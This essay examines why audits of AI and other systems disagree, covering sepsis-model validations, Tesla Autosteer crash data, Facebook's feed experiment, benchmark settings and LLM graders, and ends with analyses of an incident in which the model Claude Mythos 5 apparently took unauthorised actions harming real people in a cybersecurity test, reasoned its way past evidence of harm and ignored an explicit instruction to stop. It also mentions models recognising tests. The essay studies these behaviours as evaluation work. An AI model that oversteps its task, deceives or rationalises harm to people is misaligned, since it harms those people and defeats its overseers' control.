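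Cull and colleagues' result on survival doesn't contradict that of Kamran and colleagues, who measured whether the model detects sepsis before doctors do. Alerts might save lives by making busy staff act on a suspicion they already had. But Cull and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison, so their result could also reflect other changes in the hospital's care over the same period, and they called it "hypothesis generating". Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

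Differences between hospitals don't explain the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the original model and got an average of 0.65. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. The average depends on a choice of cut-off, because it includes the 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues but not the 0.87 or the 0.47.

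### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time independent auditors largely agreed. Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 validation in emergency departments found 0.90. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The revised model therefore passes the test that the original failed at Michigan.

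These figures leave out some patients, however. Epic advises that scores in the first hour are unreliable until a blood count result is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where it removed 30%, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases if it caught none of the excluded ones. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the alerts should use the lower figure.

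The original model also did better in this study than in earlier ones, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. One likely reason is that the study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, while the earlier Michigan studies covered only inpatients. Patients with minor injuries, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to score as low risk.

The choice of records can substantially change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits and stays in Massachusetts, 68% of which were emergency visits that did not lead to admission. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

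Dutta and colleagues also applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The research definition, Sepsis-3, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition used in Medicare's quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. An auditor who required at least 0.90 would pass the model under the Medicare definition and fail it under the other two. The cut-off time also affected the result. When only scores from before the first lactate order were counted, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

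Auditors also choose whether to judge the model once per patient or every time it produces a score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both analyses for 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The analysis by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had it, and the AUROC was 0.86. The analysis by prediction checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, and the average AUROC was 0.62. There were 6 false alerts for each true one in the analysis by patient and 24 in the analysis by prediction.

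Tuttle and colleagues argue that the analysis by patient overstates the model's performance, because it uses the time sepsis began to decide which scores to count. A nurse who gets an alert doesn't know when sepsis began. But the fall to 0.62 may be unusually large. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour window and got 0.84 in an analysis by prediction, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour window. Both studies used versions that the hospitals had retrained on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version.

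### Missing miles in the Autosteer data

Tesla's Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles to keep a car in its lane, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. NHTSA investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. In January 2017 it reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. It measured the rate as crashes with an airbag deployment per mile driven, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. The finding was widely covered, and Tesla promoted it, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

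NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland with no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, requested them in February 2017 and sued in June. The agency then formally refused, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency's position, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

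Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) explains what was wrong with NHTSA's comparison of crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed. The comparison required each car's mileage at installation. NHTSA had asked Tesla for this figure, but Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it. The two readings were identical for some cars, which gave the exact mileage, but for others they were far apart, or one or both were missing. NHTSA left out the miles it couldn't assign to either period but kept the crashes.

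Missing mileage records can reverse a result. In an invented example, a group of cars has 10 crashes in 10 million miles before an update and 12 crashes in 10 million miles after it. The rate rises 20%, from 1.0 to 1.2 crashes per million miles. If the records for half of the earlier miles are missing but all 10 crashes are still on file, the earlier rate appears to be 10 crashes in 5 million miles, or 2.0 per million, and the update seems to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

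The actual data had gaps of several kinds, with miles given here in millions:

| Mileage records around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
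| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result. The rate fell from 86/64.8 = 1.33 crashes per million miles to 192/235.9 = 0.81, a drop of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes came from cars that NHTSA had assigned no earlier miles. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21, an increase of 59%.

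The 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings drove about 59 million miles in that gap, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for them before installation. The overall crash rate rose by 17% if all those miles came before installation, and fell by 51% if they all came after it. The data can't support NHTSA's figure because the records don't show how to divide those miles, and this calculation still leaves out the unknown earlier miles of the 14,260 cars with only one reading.

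The complete records don't firmly support the opposite finding either. They cover only 13% of the cars, which may not have been typical. With 32 crashes before installation and 64 after, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.4, so the increase is only just statistically significant. Quality Control Systems found a larger increase when it ran a regression that allowed for mileage, but in that regression, cars driven further were less likely to have crashed. This could mean that even the complete records contain errors, or that crashed cars spent time off the road. The company said it couldn't judge whether the data were trustworthy.

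It also criticized the design of NHTSA's study. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, so some of the miles before Autosteer were driven without those features too. NHTSA could have asked for data on cars of the same models that never received Autosteer, which would have shown how much crash rates were changing without it.

Other analyses found smaller effects. *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Morgan, 2019) quotes Peter Bishop, a safety engineer who tentatively concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference to the rate of airbag deployments. The Highway Loss Data Institute used insurance records, which don't depend on Tesla's mileage readings. It linked Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer, to 13% fewer collision claims but found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for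 damage to other people's property.

By May 2018, before it released the data, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis appeared in February 2019, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the work "with interest" (*Tesla safety rating labelled implausible new report*). The original claim had by then stood for just over two years. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have found the problem, but NHTSA released it only after a lawsuit.

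### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

Autosteer's crash figures were wrong because the records had gaps. Even a study with complete records can mislead if the system changes partway through.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment conducted with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and ranks the posts. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook but showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm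 protects people from misinformation.

But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta designed these temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how many people viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the period they examined. They concluded that the changes could account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

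A rough calculation suggests that correcting for the emergency changes would shrink the finding but not reverse it. Suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy items for every 59 in the usual feed. If the changes had cut the usual feed's number by 24%, it would otherwise have been 59/0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. The true correction could well be smaller, since the drop began more than a third of the way through the experiment.

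Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the 24% figure is uncertain. They rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports of misinformation. A surge of false claims about the election could also have hidden some of the effect of Meta's changes, in which case the true figure would be higher.

*Science*, which had published the experiment, published the critique in September 2024 with an editorial and a letter of reply from the original authors, Courthouse News reports. Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. This answers part of the objection, since the experiment does show how the two feeds compared during those three months. The emergency changes don't invalidate that comparison, because random assignment made the two groups of users alike. But the caution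 doesn't mention that the algorithm changed partway through, which readers needed to know before applying the result to an ordinary year.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm at the time, but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The number of changes, 63, came from a congressional committee's report. The critique nevertheless appeared 14 months after the paper and almost four years after the experiment. Repeating the critique's analysis for a later period would be harder, because Facebook has not updated the dataset since 2022. The exact timing and effects of most of the changes are still not public.

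Guess and colleagues had preregistered their study, so Meta knew in advance what they would measure. According to University College Dublin's account of the critique, platforms don't have to announce significant changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could therefore improve its feed while researchers are watching and change it back afterwards. They don't claim that Meta did this, and the election gave the company an obvious reason to act against misinformation.

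The same collaboration is still publishing results from 2020 data. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a July 2026 paper, which found that most users rarely saw content from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and that removing it did not measurably change their beliefs. It also warns that technology companies may use the paper to clear themselves of blame. That research also took place on live feeds during the 2020 election, so its relevance today depends on how closely those feeds resembled the ones people see now.

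An auditor can try to prevent this kind of change by asking the developer to freeze the version under test, or detect it by repeating a fixed set of prompts throughout the audit. If the clinic's chatbot gave 6 harmful answers to the same 100 prompts in each of the first two weeks and 2 in each of the next two, the developer may well have changed something in between. The four-week average of 4% would then describe neither version, and it would meet the clinic's 5% limit even if the developer later restored the first version, which had a 6% rate.

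## The choice of test conditions and scoring for language models

Two auditors who test the same version of a language model can still disagree, because each has to decide how to word the prompts, whether to offer multiple-choice answers, which tools and how much computation the model can use, how many attempts it gets, and who or what grades the answers. If they work separately, they will rarely make all the same choices.

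Some of these settings can change a score by more than 80 percentage points, though they look too minor to mention in a report. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, describes a test that limited each answer to five tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Five tokens are enough for a multiple-choice letter, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The grading program searched the error messages for letters, and a few accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. In another test, the software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software stopped it before it could answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

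Both were errors that any auditor would correct after looking at the raw output. Most differences in test conditions are harder to resolve because both settings are defensible.

### The computing budget

An AI agent works on a task in many steps. It might run a program, read the error message and try again. Each step uses tokens, so evaluators set a budget and count the attempt as a failure if the agent runs out.

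Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how much the budget matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
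|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a compute budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Two auditors using different budgets could therefore probably get similar results for the clinic's chatbot, but not for a hacking agent.

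The gains on the software benchmarks are small because the table's comparison starts at the top of the usual range of token budgets. AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Some published tests use budgets of 1 million tokens or less, so an auditor who copied them would miss most of this improvement.

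The token budget has an even larger effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety policy required extra precautions once a model could reliably do a full day's hacking, an auditor using the smaller budget would clear a model that an auditor using the larger budget would not.

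Token budgets matter because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

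The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every five months with the smaller budget, they would double about every three months with the larger one.

There are still reasons to use a small token budget. In March 2026, AISI reported that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives two more of the institute's reasons. Keeping the limit at 2.5 million tokens makes new results comparable with old ones, and without a limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, which requires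 some failures to show where a model's ability runs out.

### Attempts and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and counted the best one. This raised scores by 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) to 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first answer. Most of the gain usually came within the first few submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam it took about a dozen.

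In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on how the model is used. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine can't tell the chatbot which answer is correct.

Counting the best answer can also hide a problem. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the first or last answer instead in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench. There, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, which is the answer a patient would see.

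### METR's estimates of time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons, mostly for software tasks. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives $t = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3 hours. Two auditors can therefore describe the same curve with numbers that differ by a factor of four.

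The estimates are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the figure literally. The model had solved most of the tasks, few of the remaining ones were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

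METR responded by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November, and its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and others that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An auditor who tested only coding would rate the same models more highly.

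Several checks show which parts of METR's results depend on analytic choices. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new testing software, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) said that its results increasingly depended on analytic choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

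Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

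ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the human completion times behind METR's time horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the average as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

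The growth rate is steadier than the horizons themselves because a mistake in the human times tends to affect every model alike. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's is still right. A token limit affects some models more than others, which is why it changed AISI's trend so much. ErnestScribbler also points out that the growth rate could be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because the human times on those tasks would then be too short. This possible bias can't be checked with the available data.

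### Whether chatbots lean left

The dispute over chatbots' politics is largely about question format. In 2023, Fabio Motoki and colleagues reported that ChatGPT leaned left. They gave it the Political Compass Test and compared its usual answers with those it gave when told to answer as a supporter of a particular party. *MillStone* (2025) lists other early studies that used similar multiple-choice quizzes.

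The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places people on two scales, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. It has no neutral answer. A chatbot that has to agree or disagree that the rich pay too much tax might disagree, which counts as left-wing. If a user asked it about this in conversation, it might give arguments on both sides and take no position.

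*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different ones again when the format was open-ended. Even forced answers depended on how the prompt forced the choice and on small changes in wording.

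Researchers continued to use forced choices, partly for practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses, and written answers would have taken far more computing. It also cites evidence that different questionnaires usually show a lean in the same direction.

More recent tests support that evidence. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models with three sets of questions, and all six leaned left on all three. On 1,540 questions from a survey of Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, this rose to 75% to 82%. But the answers shifted considerably when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. A model may therefore adapt its answers to the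 kind of person it infers the auditor to be, in which case the test partly measures that inference.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that forced choices may have created the left lean. It gave one model the beginnings of sentences to complete, and the model typically set out several points of view. A classifier placed almost all of the responses slightly on the Republican side. This result covers only one model, though, and the classifier is itself a scoring choice.

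The format can't be the whole explanation, because another test that asked for a yes or no found no left lean. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss political questionnaire about broad principles and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models were closest to the left. But when asked how they would vote, yes or no, on specific proposals from actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right.

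Two of the models Barmettler tested answered no in 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. An auditor using a quiz could easily mistake this for a political lean. If 70 of 100 proposals came from the left, a model that rejected everything would match the right's position 70 times. The language of the question also affected the answers. One model gave the same answer across languages 98% of the time, and another only 50%.

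Auditors can use both forced choices and written answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers on a five-point scale because they are easy to compare, and written answers because a tendency to agree with any statement can distort the scale results. Which result should count depends on how people will use the model. Written answers are better evidence for a chatbot that discusses politics with voters, while forced choices more closely match the task of a program that approves or rejects political advertisements.

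Auditors can also disagree about where the political centre is. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as they did with no instructions, although the Political Compass Test placed their usual answers on the libertarian left. An auditor who disagrees with the test's definition of the centre could accept the recorded answers and still reject that placement.

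### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason at length before answering. It used four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed completely on the hardest ones, however much computing they used. Many readers concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

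Alex Lawsen and other critics replied that the test caused some of the failures. Later replications supported one of their two main objections much more than the other.

The objection that held up was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, $N$ pairs, each an actor and an agent, cross a river in a boat that holds $k$ people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a solution exists exactly when $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross. The replication confirmed that the Apple study had included impossible versions and scored the models as failing them. Models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

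The other objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. The Apple study asked for every move, and the list roughly doubles in length with each added disk. At 10 tokens a move, 8 disks take about 2,550 tokens and 15 disks take about 330,000. An output limit could therefore explain failures with 15 disks but not with 8. The replication asked models for only a few moves at a time, and they still began to fail at around 8 disks.

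*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so the limit was not the main problem there. This doesn't fully settle whether the models were unable to produce the full list of moves, because models tend to write less when a puzzle gets too hard. Some may have stopped early to avoid writing a long list.

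The scoring rule could also have made the decline look more sudden than it was, because a single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect answer is $0.999^{255} \approx 77\%$ with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. An auditor who scored individual moves would report 99.9% at all three sizes.

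Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would print the moves, and they did well in a small trial. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could follow it for hundreds of steps without a mistake, which an auditor needs to know when deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised for hours. But if the agent will be allowed to write and run programs, a test that forbids this will underestimate it.

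### Graders

Many audits require judgments about written answers, which are easier to dispute than whether a disk is on the right peg. Auditors often have another language model make these judgments. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, used one to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

Even an accurate grader can change a verdict when the thing it looks for is rare. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is

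$$ps + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose 3% of the clinic chatbot's answers are harmful. A grader that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones will report $0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 5.8\%$, and the chatbot will fail the clinic's 5% limit. If another grader catches the same share but wrongly flags only 1%, it will report 3.8% and the chatbot will pass. Testing more prompts won't resolve the disagreement, because both graders will keep making the same kinds of mistake.

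An auditor can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having pharmacists grade a sample of the same answers, then use these estimates to correct the result, though the correction is only as accurate as the pharmacists' grades. In July 2025, AISI published a statistical framework for assessing an automated grader and answering the evaluator's main question in the same analysis.

### Typical use and worst case

Auditors can defend different test conditions by saying that they were answering different questions, as with the ordinary and hostile prompts for the clinic's chatbot. The same applies to the number of attempts. Suppose the chatbot has a 1% chance of revealing how to misuse a drug each time someone asks. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of getting an answer.

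The same applies to computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with large budgets show what well-funded users could achieve, and tests with small budgets what people with few resources could. A regulator worried about hostile governments should give more weight to the large-budget tests.

Good results on benchmarks don't always carry over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and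 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projection, which converted scores on one index into METR's measure, and the kinds of task also differed.

According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to recognize some kinds of test, so a test may be a poor guide to typical use even if its prompts look ordinary.

The defence fails if the auditor can't name anyone who needs to know how the system performs under the chosen conditions. For example, nobody needs to know how GPT-5.4 performs when every request fails. The defence also fails if the auditor chose the conditions after seeing the results, or left them out of the verdict. "Safe for patients who ask once" and "unsafe against repeated attempts" are compatible verdicts, but they conflict if shortened to "safe" and "unsafe".

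### What a report needs to state

For readers to compare two audits, each report needs to give at least:

- the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and any filters or other software around the model;
- the full prompts, including any hidden instructions, and the form of answer they asked for;
- the tools available, the token and time limits, and the number of attempts;
- any feedback the model received between attempts, and whether the score counts its first, last or best answer;
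- the grader, its instructions and its measured error rates;
- the number of runs that crashed, hit a limit or gave no answer, and how the auditor counted them.

A written description may still leave something out. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* recommends specifying the settings in code that others can run. A reader of a report might easily overlook a five-token limit, but anyone who ran the code would see the error messages.

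McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets instead of a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the score at that budget is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Suppose one auditor reports that an agent completes 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and another reports 45% with 50 million. Both results may lie on the same curve of score against budget, and either auditor could check by running the test at the other's budget.

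McFadyen and colleagues recommend that auditors comparing an old model with a new one give both the same range of token budgets. But the same number of tokens can cost more on one model than on the other, and the price per token tends to fall over time. A company choosing between two models may care more about what each can do for $10 than for 10 million tokens, so it helps if the report also gives the cost.

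## Different explanations of the same behaviour

Auditors who run the same test and get the same score can still disagree about why the system behaved as it did. Their explanations matter because they lead to different predictions about how the system will behave outside the test.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people in 9 of its 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. They agree on most of what happened but reportedly differ over why newer models did better in similar tests.

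### Two analyses of the July incident

Only AISI is an independent auditor here, because Anthropic built the model. But AISI was investigating an incident that its own test design had helped cause. It had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The Record quotes AISI's acknowledgement that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI therefore had a motive to blame the model rather than the test, and Anthropic had the opposite motive. Even so, Anthropic called its model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

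Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how Anthropic restarted the model many times from various points in the record of one run, without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the unauthorised action in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. From later points, when the action was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record showed that the people were real.

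The first of two AISI studies, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), restarted the model just before a decisive step. The researchers gave it a summary of its work so far, as agents often get on long tasks, and added up to 16 clarifications that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 attempts. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to go ahead, it still did so in 3 of 25.

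The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the situation. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task, so its answers didn't predict its actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the person was real.

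The two analyses seem to conflict because a warning cut the rate to 13% in Anthropic's replays but made no difference in AISI's. The results probably differ because Anthropic's warning came before the model had started, while AISI's came when it was about to act. Anthropic's later replays look much like AISI's. An auditor could reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 responds to evidence of harm after running only the early replays, or that it doesn't after running only the late ones.

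Agreement between the two analyses is not entirely independent confirmation, because the teams discussed their findings with each other and started from the same records. Both also used Claude models to simulate the environment and language models to classify the results, so they may share some mistakes. AISI said in October that it was also sharing the transcripts with METR, which neither built the model nor ran the test, for independent review.

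### Why the model carried on

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was probably "motivated reasoning", in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task, though it could have been an honest mistake. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the person was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. One was that the date was 2026, which supposedly showed that the surroundings were artificial.

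This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person was real and good reasons were available only for that conclusion. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos 5 is also evidence against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions during testing, and that measurements of its internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking the rules at the time. Those were different actions, however, and the model may have been confused in July.

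Anthropic hypothesises that the late replays reflect "momentum", a model's tendency to continue what it has already started. Motivated reasoning would also lead the model to ignore late warnings, and both may be at work. Researchers could try to tell them apart by opening an easy, permitted route to the goal halfway through. A model whose reasoning serves the task should take it, while a model driven by momentum should carry on as before. Järviniemi and colleagues say they don't know enough about the training to explain the behaviour with high confidence.

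### Why newer models did better

In AISI's second study, eight models each faced 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges at least twice. The researchers counted how often each model reached the last stage of an unauthorised action against an outsider, and looked at the reasons it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
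| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
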